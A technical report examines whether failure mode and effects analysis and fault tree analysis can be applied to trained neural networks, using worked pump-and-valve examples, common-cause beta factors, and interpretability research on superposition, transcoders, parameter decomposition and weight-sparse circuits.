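# FMEA and Fault Trees Applied to Neural Networks: The Assumptions of Separable Parts and Independent Failures

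## How FMEA and fault trees work, and what they assume

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis to study how failures of parts can lead to the failure of a whole system. In FMEA, the analyst works up from the parts, listing the ways each one can fail and tracing what each failure does to the system. Fault tree analysis starts with one unwanted event, such as an engine that will not shut off, and works down to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Makers of aircraft, spacecraft, nuclear plants, cars and medical devices use both methods.

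The two methods developed around hardware. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA, traces fault trees to the US missile and aerospace programmes of the early 1960s. It recounts that early in the Apollo project, the calculated chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back was so low that NASA became reluctant to use such calculations. NASA relied instead on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry adopted quantitative methods sooner, after Three Mile Island in 1979.

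Trained neural networks are now used in some of the kinds of machine that engineers analyse with FMEA and fault trees, and engineers have tried to apply both methods to the networks too. Whether this works depends on what the methods assume about the system being analysed, and most of those assumptions become clear only from the details of how the methods work.

In this report, a failure is a departure from required behaviour. A fault is a defect or condition that can lead to a failure. A component is a part with its own function, boundary and failure criterion, which an engineer can assess separately from the rest of the system.

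### FMEA

The classic written procedure is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers usually call by its number, MIL-STD-1629A. The analyst first defines what the system must do in each phase of its mission, in what environment and for how long, and what counts as failure for each item. The analyst then draws a functional block diagram, which shows how the parts act on one another, and a reliability block diagram, which shows which functions depend on which others. These diagrams are needed before the analysis proper can start because the analyst will trace failures through them.

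The analyst then records each item's failure modes on a worksheet. A failure mode is the way an observer sees the item fail, such as a pump not starting or a valve sticking shut. To help identify these, the analyst checks every output against the same list of typical conditions: it comes too early, does not come when it should, is intermittent, does not stop, is lost during operation, or is degraded. The last entry on the list covers conditions peculiar to the system.

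For each failure mode, the analyst records the effect on the item itself (the local effect), on the assembly that contains it (the next-level effect) and on the whole system (the end effect). Other worksheet columns cover how an operator would notice the failure and anything that compensates for it, such as a backup. Finally, the analyst assigns a severity category based on the worst potential consequence. Category I (catastrophic) means a death or the loss of the aircraft, ship or missile. Category II (critical) means severe injury or major damage that ends the mission. Category III (marginal) means minor injury, or minor damage that causes delay or reduced performance. Category IV (minor) covers failures that only cause unscheduled repair.

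Take a cooling system with two identical pumps, either of which can supply enough water alone, and one valve through which both must deliver. Without water the machine overheats and suffers major damage. A cut-down worksheet looks like this:

| Item | Failure mode | Local effect | Next-level effect | End effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | Does not start | No flow from pump A | Pump B alone feeds the valve | Cooling continues | IV |
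| Pump B | Does not start | No flow from pump B | Pump A alone feeds the valve | Cooling continues | IV |
| Shared valve | Stays shut | No flow through the valve | No water leaves the cooling system | Machine overheats | II |

The valve is a single point of failure. FMEA is best at finding such points early, while the design is still cheap to change.

An analyst can fill in the worksheet by hardware or by function. The hardware approach starts from a list of physical items, which drawings and schematics must identify uniquely, and usually works upward from the smallest. In the functional approach, the analyst lists the outputs the system is supposed to deliver and considers how each could go wrong. The Department of Defense meant this approach for systems whose hardware items can't yet be identified, or that are so complex that the analyst has to work from the top down. It is more promising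 for anything without a parts list, but the analyst still has to state each function and what counts as failing to perform it.

The worksheet above has no row for losing both pumps, though that wrecks the machine as surely as losing the valve does, because under the standard the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system. However, if an operator could not notice a failure, the analyst must also consider what a second one would do, and for a back-up item the analyst must assume the condition that called for the back-up. Either rule would add a row for pump B failing with pump A already down. Checking every combination is impractical as a general policy, since a hundred failure modes make 4,950 pairs. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a matrix for double failures but find it feasible only for systems with few redundant components.

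Analysts also want to know which rows to worry about first. MIL-STD-1629A offers a criticality number for each failure mode,

$$C_m = \beta \, \alpha \, \lambda_p \, t,$$

where $\lambda_p$ is the failure rate of the part, $t$ its operating time, $\alpha$ the fraction of the part's failures that take this particular form, and $\beta$ the probability that the failure, once it happens, leads to the loss in question. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the beta factor for redundant parts, which comes up below.) If the analyst has listed every potential failure mode of a part, the $\alpha$ values add up to one. So a complete list is built into the arithmetic. The $\beta$ values, on the other hand, are the analyst's judgement, and the Department of Defense wanted the resulting numbers to serve only as indicators of relative priority.

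The list of failure modes may be too long to work through, as in the NASA handbook's example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. From experience with this type of amplifier, 90% of failures are open circuits, which do no harm while the other amplifier works, and 5% are short circuits, which bring down the system. The last 5% cover 28 further modes, such as a weak signal or an intermittent ground. The analyst counts all 28 as critical without tracing them. This gives a system failure probability of 2 in 10,000 from single failures, against 2 in 1,000 if every amplifier failure were counted as critical. The shortcut is reasonable, but it works only because people have seen enough of these amplifiers fail to put the remaining modes at 5% of failures.

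The risk priority number, a simpler score, became common later, especially in car manufacturing. It multiplies three ratings, usually from 1 to 10: how severe the effect is, how often the cause occurs, and how hard the failure is to detect before it does harm. The product runs from 1 to 1,000 and needs no failure rates. But the ratings are ranks, and multiplying ranks means little. A lethal but rare and easily detected failure might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and rank below a nuisance that scores 3 × 5 × 4 = 60. Because a team can always agree on three ratings, even without data, the risk priority number is easy to apply to new technology.

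### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the top event, the system failure the analyst wants to explain. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts get this event wrong surprisingly often, and recommend writing the success criterion first. If a cooling system succeeds when two of its three pumps start and run for twelve hours, then it fails when two pumps either do not start or stop too early. Each tree has one top event and includes only causes the analyst judges realistic, so it does not model everything that could go wrong. Three trees were enough for the Minuteman missile, with inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and fault launch as their top events.

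The analyst starts with the top event and identifies its immediate causes, which are the nearest events that are together necessary and sufficient for it. If no water comes out of a tap, for example, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water reaches it. The analyst then identifies the immediate causes of no water reaching the tap, and so on back along the pipe. Going straight to "the water company has cut the supply" would skip the blocked tap and everything between the tap and the water company.

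Events are joined by gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Every event is binary, so a component has either failed in the stated way or not. The branching stops at basic events, which the analyst gives a probability and does not analyse further. The analyst has to judge where to stop. A valve may have over a hundred parts, but there are failure data for valves and hardly any for their parts, so the handbook advises stopping at the valve. The analyst should go deeper only to expose something that two branches share, such as a power supply.

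For the cooling system, let $V$ stand for "the valve stays shut" and $A$ and $B$ for "pump A does not start" and "pump B does not start". The top event, no water when the machine needs it, has two immediate causes: the valve stays shut, or no water reaches the valve. No water reaches the valve only if both pumps fail. In Boolean notation, with a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND,

$$T = V + (A \cdot B).$$

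Written this way, the tree shows its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two, $\{V\}$ and $\{A, B\}$, and the second is the combination that the FMEA worksheet missed. In a larger tree the analyst, or more often a program, multiplies out the Boolean expression and removes redundant terms. The NASA handbook gives the example of a rocket thruster that keeps firing after the command to stop. Its eight basic events expand into several dozen terms, which reduce to seven minimal cut sets of two events each. The designers can see from this, before assigning any probabilities, that no single failure on the tree can cause the overrun.

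To get a number for the top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds up the products:

$$P(T) \approx \sum_i \; \prod_{j \in M_i} P(E_j),$$

where $M_i$ is the $i$-th minimal cut set and $E_j$ a basic event in it. For the thruster, with invented but plausible failure probabilities, the sum is about 2.3 in 10,000. A single cut set supplies 2.0 of the 2.3: the timer does not time out and the operator does not hit the emergency switch.

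The two operations in the formula differ a good deal in how safe they are. Adding is harmless. The probability that at least one of two events occurs is $P(A) + P(B)$ minus the probability of both, so the plain sum can only overstate it, however the events depend on each other. Multiplying is another matter. The exact rule for an AND gate is

$$P(A \cdot B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A),$$

the probability of $A$ times the probability of $B$ given that $A$ has happened. The formula above replaces $P(B \mid A)$ with $P(B)$, and that is correct only under independence, which means that the probability of both failures equals the product of their separate probabilities. If pump B always fails when pump A does, the right answer is $P(A)$, and the product understates it by a factor of $1/P(B)$. AND gates are also where redundancy sits in a tree, so this error strikes exactly the features that designers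 put in for safety.

### Two pumps and a valve, with numbers

Suppose each pump fails to start on 1 demand in 100 and the valve stays shut on 1 demand in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands. The valve adds another 0.0001, so the system fails on about 0.0002 of demands, or 1 in 5,000.

Real pumps of the same make share a design, a supplier, a maintenance crew and a room. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components through one shared cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues give as examples an undetected flaw in a batch, a harsh environment, several valves left in the wrong position after maintenance, and check valves installed backwards and never tested. Analysts can add some of these causes to the tree as separate events. For the rest, they usually use the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that its redundant partners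 share.

If the beta factor is 0.1, one pump failure in ten is of a kind that disables both pumps, which happens on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands. The other nine tenths are independent, so they disable both pumps on (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081 of demands. Adding the valve's 0.0001 gives a total of about 0.0012. Although the pumps' individual failure records are unchanged, the system fails roughly six times as often as in the first calculation.

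The two calculations also lead to different advice. In the first, the valve accounts for half the risk, so it is the obvious part to improve. In the second, the valve accounts for about 8% of the risk and the pumps' shared causes for 85%. Adding a third identical pump would seem to halve the risk if failures were independent, from 0.0002 to 0.0001. If the shared causes disable the third pump as well, adding it reduces the risk in the second calculation only from 0.0012 to 0.0011.

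The seal example in the NASA handbook shows the same effect more starkly. A container that brings samples back to Earth must have no more than a 1 in 10 million chance of failing to contain them. One rubber O-ring fails with probability 1 in 1,000. If failures are independent, three O-rings in a row all fail with probability 1 in a billion, which is a hundred times better than the requirement. The handbook then adds a beta factor of 0.1, which raises the probability to 1 in 10,000, a thousand times worse than the requirement. With that factor included, three identical seals are only ten times less likely to fail than one, rather than a million times.

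In the rest of the example, the designers try to make the failures more independent. They put a metal seal between two O-rings, set the O-rings in different planes so that one stray fibre cannot foul both, and add a fused plug. This diversity is estimated to lower the beta factor to 0.01, which gives a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. Adding a special tape against contamination, which itself fails one time in ten, lowers the probability to 1 in a million, still ten times too high. Throughout, the independent part of the calculation stays at one or two in a billion, too small to affect the result.

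The beta factors in this example are assumed values. The first is 0.1, and the second is ten times lower because the new design looks that much better. For industrial pumps and valves, analysts can instead use specialised databases that record how often several failed together. Without such a record, the beta factor is a judgement, and the final answer is very nearly proportional to it. Stamatelatos and colleagues call top-event probabilities of 1 in a billion or lower "fictitious", a sign that the tree omits likelier routes to the top event, such as several parts failing together.

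### Random and systematic failure

Behind the probabilities of basic events there is usually a physical picture. Bearings wear and contacts corrode, and across a large population of similar parts these processes produce failures at a fairly steady rate. This is random failure: failure from physical wear or chance, to which an engineer can give a rate over time. With a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of failure within time $t$ is

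$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t,$$

where the approximation holds for small $\lambda t$. The constant rate is itself an assumption. The NASA handbook spells it out: the maker has weeded out the parts that would fail early, none has yet begun to wear out, and what remains is purely random.

A systematic failure comes from the design or, for a learned system, from the training, and it recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. A pump whose impeller is too small for cold, thick oil will fail every time the oil is cold and thick. This kind of failure has no rate per hour in the sense above, because it depends on the conditions rather than on how long the pump has run. A second pump of the same design would fail under the same conditions. Redundancy protects against random failures but not against a systematic failure that all the copies share.

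Software fails only systematically, since code does not wear out. Older standards left it out, and the Department of Defense stated in 1980 that its procedure does not apply to software. By 2002 NASA's analysts could hardly do the same, and one of the handbook's examples is a computer system with redundant processors, memory units and data buses. The tree breaks the hardware down in detail, with failure rates per hour and separate models of how each unit recovers from errors. The application software is a single basic event, with an assumed failure probability of 0.03 and no breakdown of its causes. It is still the largest single contributor to the system's failure probability of 0.067 over a 100-hour mission.

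One can still assign a probability to a systematic failure, but the randomness comes from the inputs, because the code is fixed. The probability that the software fails on a demand is the probability that the next demand is one it mishandles. This depends on the operating distribution, which is the relative frequency of the situations the system encounters in use. The same code can therefore have a different failure probability in a different setting.

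### What a neural network is, and how it fails

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and passes them through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a non-linear function $f$, such as one that replaces every negative result with zero. The layer's output is $h = f(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is its input and the entries of $W$ and $b$ are parameters. The last layer gives the network's output, such as a score for "pedestrian ahead". Small networks have thousands of parameters and the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

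Training sets these values. The parameters start out random. The training program runs the network on examples for which it has the right answer, and a formula called the loss measures how far off the outputs are. Calculus then gives, for every parameter at once, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program nudges all of them that way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta),$$

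with $\theta$ for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. It does this over and over, often millions of times. Engineers choose the examples, the arrangement of layers and the loss. They do not choose the value of any particular weight, and they write no specification for what a given weight, or group of weights, is supposed to do. The best value for each depends on all the others. A trained network whose behaviour comes from jointly optimised parameters in this way, with no designed internal parts that have their own specifications, is a monolithic learned model.

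Such a model's errors are systematic. Engineers normally freeze the parameters before deployment, and from then on the same input gives the same output. If a detector misses a cyclist at dusk in one image, it will miss the cyclist in that image every time. (The chips it runs on do fail at random, and ordinary FMEA covers those failures.) Some systems add randomness deliberately. A language model usually draws each word at random from probabilities it has computed, so it may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. But the parameters fix the probability of a bad answer, so it stays the same each time someone asks the question.

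Suppose a car runs two copies of the detector and is in danger only if both miss the cyclist. The fault tree then joins the two misses with an AND gate. If each copy misses 1 cyclist in 100, the product rule gives 1 in 10,000 for the pair. But given the same image, the second copy misses whatever the first one missed, so $P(B \mid A) = 1$ and the pair misses 1 in 100, the same as one detector. The beta factor from the seal example is 1 here. Separately trained networks have different parameters and may miss different cyclists, so engineers have to measure how often both miss the same one.

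### The five assumptions

An FMEA needs the first three of the following assumptions, and a fault tree with numbers in it needs all five.

1. The system has separable components. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the manual for the US nuclear regulator on which NASA later built, define a system as an interacting collection of "discrete elements" and insist that an analyst be able to identify each of them. They leave the size of the elements to the analyst, who might stop at the telephone or go on to its screws. A neural network can therefore enter a tree as one component, as the software did in NASA's computer example. The tree then explains nothing about the network, and the whole weight falls on the probability in that one box.

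2. The analyst can list each component's failure modes. The list need not be perfect, since a cautious analyst can lump the remainder together and call it critical, as with the 28 amplifier modes. But somebody has to know roughly how large the remainder is.

3. Effects are traceable. FMEA follows each failure from the item to the assembly to the system, and a fault tree makes the same journey backwards, one immediate cause at a time. Both need to know what a healthy component does when it receives a bad input. Stamatelatos and colleagues have a "No Miracles" rule for this: if a component's normal working would pass a fault along, the analyst must assume that it does, and may not hope for a lucky second failure to stop it. An engineer can apply that rule to a relay, because anyone can work out from its design what it will do.

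4. The dependence between failures is known. Independence is the usual choice and the convenient one, but the method does not strictly require it. A beta factor will do, or a full set of conditional probabilities, as long as the figure comes from somewhere. What an analyst cannot do is multiply along an AND gate with no idea of $P(B \mid A)$.

5. The probabilities of basic events mean something. For a worn bearing, the number summarises what happened to many similar bearings under similar loads. For a systematic failure, it is a statement about a fixed design together with an operating distribution, and it holds only as long as the situations in use keep arriving in the proportions behind the estimate.

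## Components: does a trained network have parts in the required sense?

The first assumption, separable components, is easy to meet in a trivial way, since an analyst can draw a box around anything. For the box to be of use in an FMEA or a fault tree, it has to meet four conditions:

1. It has a boundary, so an engineer can say what is inside it, what goes in and what comes out.
2. It has a function of its own, which the engineer can state without describing the rest of the system.
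3. It has a failure criterion, which settles whether it performed that function on a given occasion.
4. It behaves in roughly the same way when other parts of the system change.

A pump meets all four. Its casing is the boundary, its function is to deliver a certain flow, and it has failed if it delivers less. If someone fits a different make of valve downstream, the pressure at the pump shifts slightly, but the pump otherwise works as before.

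The fourth condition is a matter of degree. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, defined it precisely in 1962 as near-decomposability. His example is a building that exchanges no heat with the outside. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference. In a matrix of these rates, with each room's cubicles listed together, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number $\varepsilon$. Over a few hours, each room settles to an even temperature almost regardless of the other rooms. Over several days, the rooms do affect one another, but only through their average temperatures, so one temperature per room is enough to predict what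 happens.

A fault tree represents each component as either working or failed, on the assumption that nothing else inside the component matters to the rest of the system. The equivalent for a neural network would be to group its parameters so that influence is strong within each group and either weak between groups or carried between them by a few summary quantities.

### Driving with modules and without

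Designers can divide a system into components even when it contains neural networks. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical self-driving car architecture in which eight vision components, each for a particular sensor or detection task, feed modules that combine their outputs and locate the car. Planning modules then choose a trajectory, and a control module carries it out. An end-to-end system instead uses a single network, with all its parameters trained together, to turn camera images directly into steering and braking commands.

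Here are some FMEA rows for a simplified modular car, with perception, prediction and planning modules, and for an end-to-end car. In every row, the end effect is that the car hits a pedestrian.

| Car | Item | Failure mode | Next-level effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Perception | Leaves the pedestrian off the list of objects | Prediction and planning treat the road as clear |
| Modular | Prediction | Forecasts that the pedestrian will wait at the kerb | Planning keeps the car at full speed |
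| Modular | Planning | Picks a path too close to the pedestrian | The controller follows that path |
| End-to-end | Driving network | Does not brake for the pedestrian | The brakes stay off |

The worksheet for the end-to-end car no longer has rows for perception, prediction or planning, or for any other step between the image and the pedal. It still has rows for the camera, the computer chips and the brakes, and under the functional approach the analyst can write rows for the network's outputs, such as braking too late.

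The end-to-end car also lacks some of the modular car's failure criteria. In the modular car, an engineer can compare the list of objects with an image that a person has labelled, and conclude that perception failed while planning worked correctly. The end-to-end car may have no such list. Engineers can train the network to produce one as an extra output, but that doesn't guarantee that the braking command depends on it. The modular car also has places to add safeguards, such as a radar that adds objects to the list, or a rule that planning must treat anyone at the kerb as about to cross.

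The modules meet the conditions for a component less fully than the pump does, though. As the National Academies point out, a learned component has a set of training examples in place of a written specification. An engineer can tell whether the perception module got a particular image right, but has no complete statement of what the module should do. The fourth condition may fail as well. If engineers tuned the planner around a detector that reports pedestrians late, a better detector could make the planner perform worse. Each learned module is also still monolithic inside. The analyst can stop at the module, as with the valve in the fault tree. This gives more FMEA rows than the end-to-end car does, but no explanation of why the perception module misses pedestrians.

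### Layers, attention heads and neurons

Even if designers give a network no internal components, training might produce some. Most of the research on this concerns transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small, simple network that processes each token separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that the MLP computes.

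Layers, heads and neurons all have exact boundaries, because the program that runs the network defines them. The trouble starts with the second condition.

A layer has no single function. In *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues note that whole MLPs and attention heads play interesting roles in specific behaviours but also many unrelated roles across other text. Layers also do badly on the fourth condition, because a layer from one network will generally not work in another that started from different random parameters. This is true even if the two networks have the same design and accuracy, since each represents information in its own way.

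Attention heads look more promising, and some are named after what they do. A "previous token head" mostly copies information from the token just before. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a head in a small language model, but other heads in the same layer did some of the same work. The paper traces the behaviour to one pair of weight patterns that runs across the heads. Removing that pair's contribution collapsed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The model therefore has a function that an engineer can name, but it is spread across several heads, so an FMEA row for "head 1 fails" would describe only part of the loss.

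Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used an automated test of whether the examples that activate a neuron belong together. Neurons did about as well as features, the units that researchers extract with specialised tools, when the test used the strongest activations. They did noticeably worse when it used examples from their whole range of activity. The paper also examined how a model translates the Russian word for "red" and found three neurons with mixed meanings involved in one layer, rather than a neuron for red. A neuron like this has no failure criterion, because nobody can say what its value should be for a given input without knowing what the other neurons are doing.

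### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network may need to represent more features (a pedestrian, a cyclist, a plural noun) than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron values, and letting the directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose values may be negative, and has to represent three features: pedestrian, cyclist and traffic cone. It can give them three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

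$$p = (1,\ 0), \qquad c = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad t = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

When an image contains several of these things, the layer adds their directions. The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying each of the two neuron values by the matching component of the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative result with zero.

| In the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Pedestrian reading | Cyclist reading | Cone reading |
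|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cone | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one object is present, two neurons can represent three features without error. When two are present, both readings drop to half. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the layer's output is the same as for an empty road. If the three rarely occur together, these errors add little to the training loss, so training can produce this arrangement. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for a great many directions that overlap only slightly.

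Suppose an FMEA row for this layer lists the failure "neuron 2 sticks at zero." The pedestrian reading is still 1 when only a pedestrian is there, but a cyclist now gives a reading of 0.25 for both cyclist and cone. The effect depends on what is in the image, and an analyst could not predict it from a description of what neuron 2 does without the full list of directions.

Features don't quite work as components either. The pedestrian feature has a function and an obvious failure criterion, but its reading falls from 1 to 0.5 when a cyclist appears, and to 0 when a cone also appears. In Simon's terms, the entries outside the blocks aren't small. With thousands of neurons, each overlap would be much smaller, but there would be many more to add up.

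### Learned features

To find such directions in a real network, researchers train a second network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the values in a layer as a sum of a few features from a very long list. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. People or language models then label each feature based on the text that activates it.

Many features get sensible labels, so they do better than most neurons on the second condition. They can also detect things neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to text containing the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the figure for neurons was close to zero.

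However, the list of features depends on the tool's training run. When the same researchers trained two transcoders on the same layer, each with a million features but a different random starting point, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. That is only slightly more than the 20,480 units they get by counting each neuron in the layer twice, once for positive and once for negative values. Nearly half of the recurring features closely matched a single neuron. In one of their two training set-ups, many of the remaining features had barely moved from their random starting values.

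Two engineers who take apart the same pump should end up with the same list of parts. If about 98% of a list of features changes from one run to the next, most of its entries are probably not parts of the network, however sensible their labels. This result comes from one layer of one model, and some unmatched features may be real ones that the second transcoder split up differently, but an analyst would need a way to identify them.

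Shabalin and Piotrowski see their results partly as a defence of neurons. In the later layers of the models they studied, features that match single neurons make up around half of all feature activity. They also replaced MLPs with only the most active neurons plus a small learned correction. These replacements kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, though they reproduced the MLPs' outputs less exactly. A few years ago, many researchers took it for granted that neurons were hopeless as parts, but that view now looks too strong.

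### How much the recovered parts explain

Attribution graphs are meant to show how a model's features work together, which a list of features does not, though only for one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLPs with a transcoder whose features can write to all later layers, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the right initial, and these feed the output. This is close to what an FMEA analyst wants from a functional block diagram.

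On a varied set of prompts, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. For an individual prompt, the researchers make the match exact by adding the leftover errors back in as "error nodes" and fixing the attention patterns at their original values. The resulting graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. The researchers also warn that even when the outputs match exactly, the replacement may not use the same mechanism as the original.

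*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) improved the method and applied it to Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with about 8 billion parameters. Its features leave 27% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained. On average, 90% of the influence on a node in the graph comes from identified nodes and 10% from error nodes. These losses compound, so five steps that each keep 90% would leave 59%. From the input tokens to the output, 62% of the influence runs entirely through identified nodes. An analyst working backwards from an output would therefore reach an error node on the paths that carry the other 38%.

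The figures are better for smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports about 80% for the end-to-end measure and 95% for the step-by-step one on GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Larger lists of features also help, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features cuts the unexplained share by about 11%. At that rate, getting from 27% to 1% would take around thirty doublings, or a billion times as many features. They tested only a fourfold range, so the extrapolation is unreliable, but it suggests that longer lists alone won't close the gap.

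The choice of prompts is a further problem for failure analysis. Both teams kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the right token. That is reasonable for studying how a model performs a task, but the scores then don't cover the cases an FMEA is about, where the model predicts the wrong token.

A graph can also be complete and still mislead. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, built a toy network whose workings they knew. The transcoder matched the outputs but represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. This left out the intermediate stages, which an analyst would need to identify the next-level effects.

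Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the neuron values. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix of their language model, which has 67 million parameters, into a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where each piece detects one direction $v_c$ in its input and writes one direction $u_c$ to its output. They train the pieces so that only a few are necessary for any one token, and so that the output survives when the unnecessary ones are removed in any combination. The second demand rules out a cheap trick. One could invent a separate piece for every training example, each giving the right output for its own example, and reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly without learning anything about how it works.

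The decomposition left about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needs about 205 for an average token. With all the pieces switched on, the reassembled model predicts text as well as the original did after 82% of its training. With only the necessary pieces, it matches the original after 8% to 12% of training. This lower percentage reflects a modest rise in average loss, from 2.71 to about 3, because the last stretch of training brings small gains. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an older result for GPT-4, where replacing just one layer with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features gave 10% on the same measure.

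They also searched for the most damaging ways to remove the supposedly unnecessary pieces. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical predictions. A 20-step search raised the divergence to 0.8, and a 320-step search raised it to 40, where the output has little to do with the original. Removing any one of these pieces does little damage, but removing the wrong combination ruins the model. A system behaves this way when its entries outside the blocks are individually small but add up.

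Bushnaq and colleagues reply that perfect robustness may be too strict a requirement, since such a search can exploit faint interference that would rarely matter in practice. This is fair, and a deployed network doesn't lose pieces of its weight matrices at random. The result is still evidence against treating the 205 pieces as the full explanation of an output.

### Networks trained to have parts

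The best evidence for components comes from networks trained to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of internal units and connections) that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

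One fully mapped circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One unit detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the output.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and comparing the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that long lists would cause errors. If a nested list has two open brackets in its first 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, but after 40 tokens it falls to 0.05, below the 0.1 of a flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models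 of similar ability. The researchers reasoned from a known part to a failure mode to an effect on the output, as FMEA requires.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model with the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models. They have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two, so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one. The results so far are preliminary.

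### Is a circuit a component?

The quotation-mark circuit comes about as close as anything in these networks. It has a function and, on the test task, a clear failure criterion: the string ends with the wrong mark. There is some evidence for the fourth condition as well, since the circuit still did the task when the researchers held every unit outside it at its average value. (Holding the rest of the network steady is milder than letting it vary, and they don't regard the test as perfect.)

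The quotation-mark circuit is not fully separate from the rest of the network. Its four main internal parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The bracket circuit uses 6 internal channels with 283 connections, excluding some further units with another 1,217. Some units in the quotation-mark circuit keep the same meaning across all the training text, but others don't.

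A fault tree can represent a circuit that shares parts with other circuits. If one power supply feeds two pumps, for example, the analyst puts the same basic event in both branches. But they have to know about the sharing, which requires a list of the other circuits.

The failure criterion is also limited in scope because it comes from the task the researchers wrote, where exactly one of two answers is right. Failure is easy to define for "close the string". A circuit that helps a driving network detect whether a pedestrian has noticed the car would also need a criterion, but labelled images may not be enough to determine the right answer.

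The largest gap is the incomplete parts list. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. The rest of the model has no rows in the FMEA table. For NASA's amplifiers, the unexamined failure modes were estimated from experience to account for 5% of failures. Nobody has a comparable figure for a network's unexamined circuits. The share of influence that runs through error nodes can't supply one, because it measures how much of a set of correct answers remains unexplained, not how many failures do.

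### Does a decomposition exist?

Nobody has found a way to decompose trained networks into components, but the evidence doesn't show that no such decomposition exists.

There are some signs that a trained network has real parts. The small language model needs only about 2% of its pieces for any one token. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave their method from half to four times as many pieces, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by that test's count. This suggests that the number reflects something about the network, whereas lists of transcoder features keep growing as researchers allow more. The sparse models also show that training can produce parts with readable functions, at least for simple tasks and under heavy constraints.

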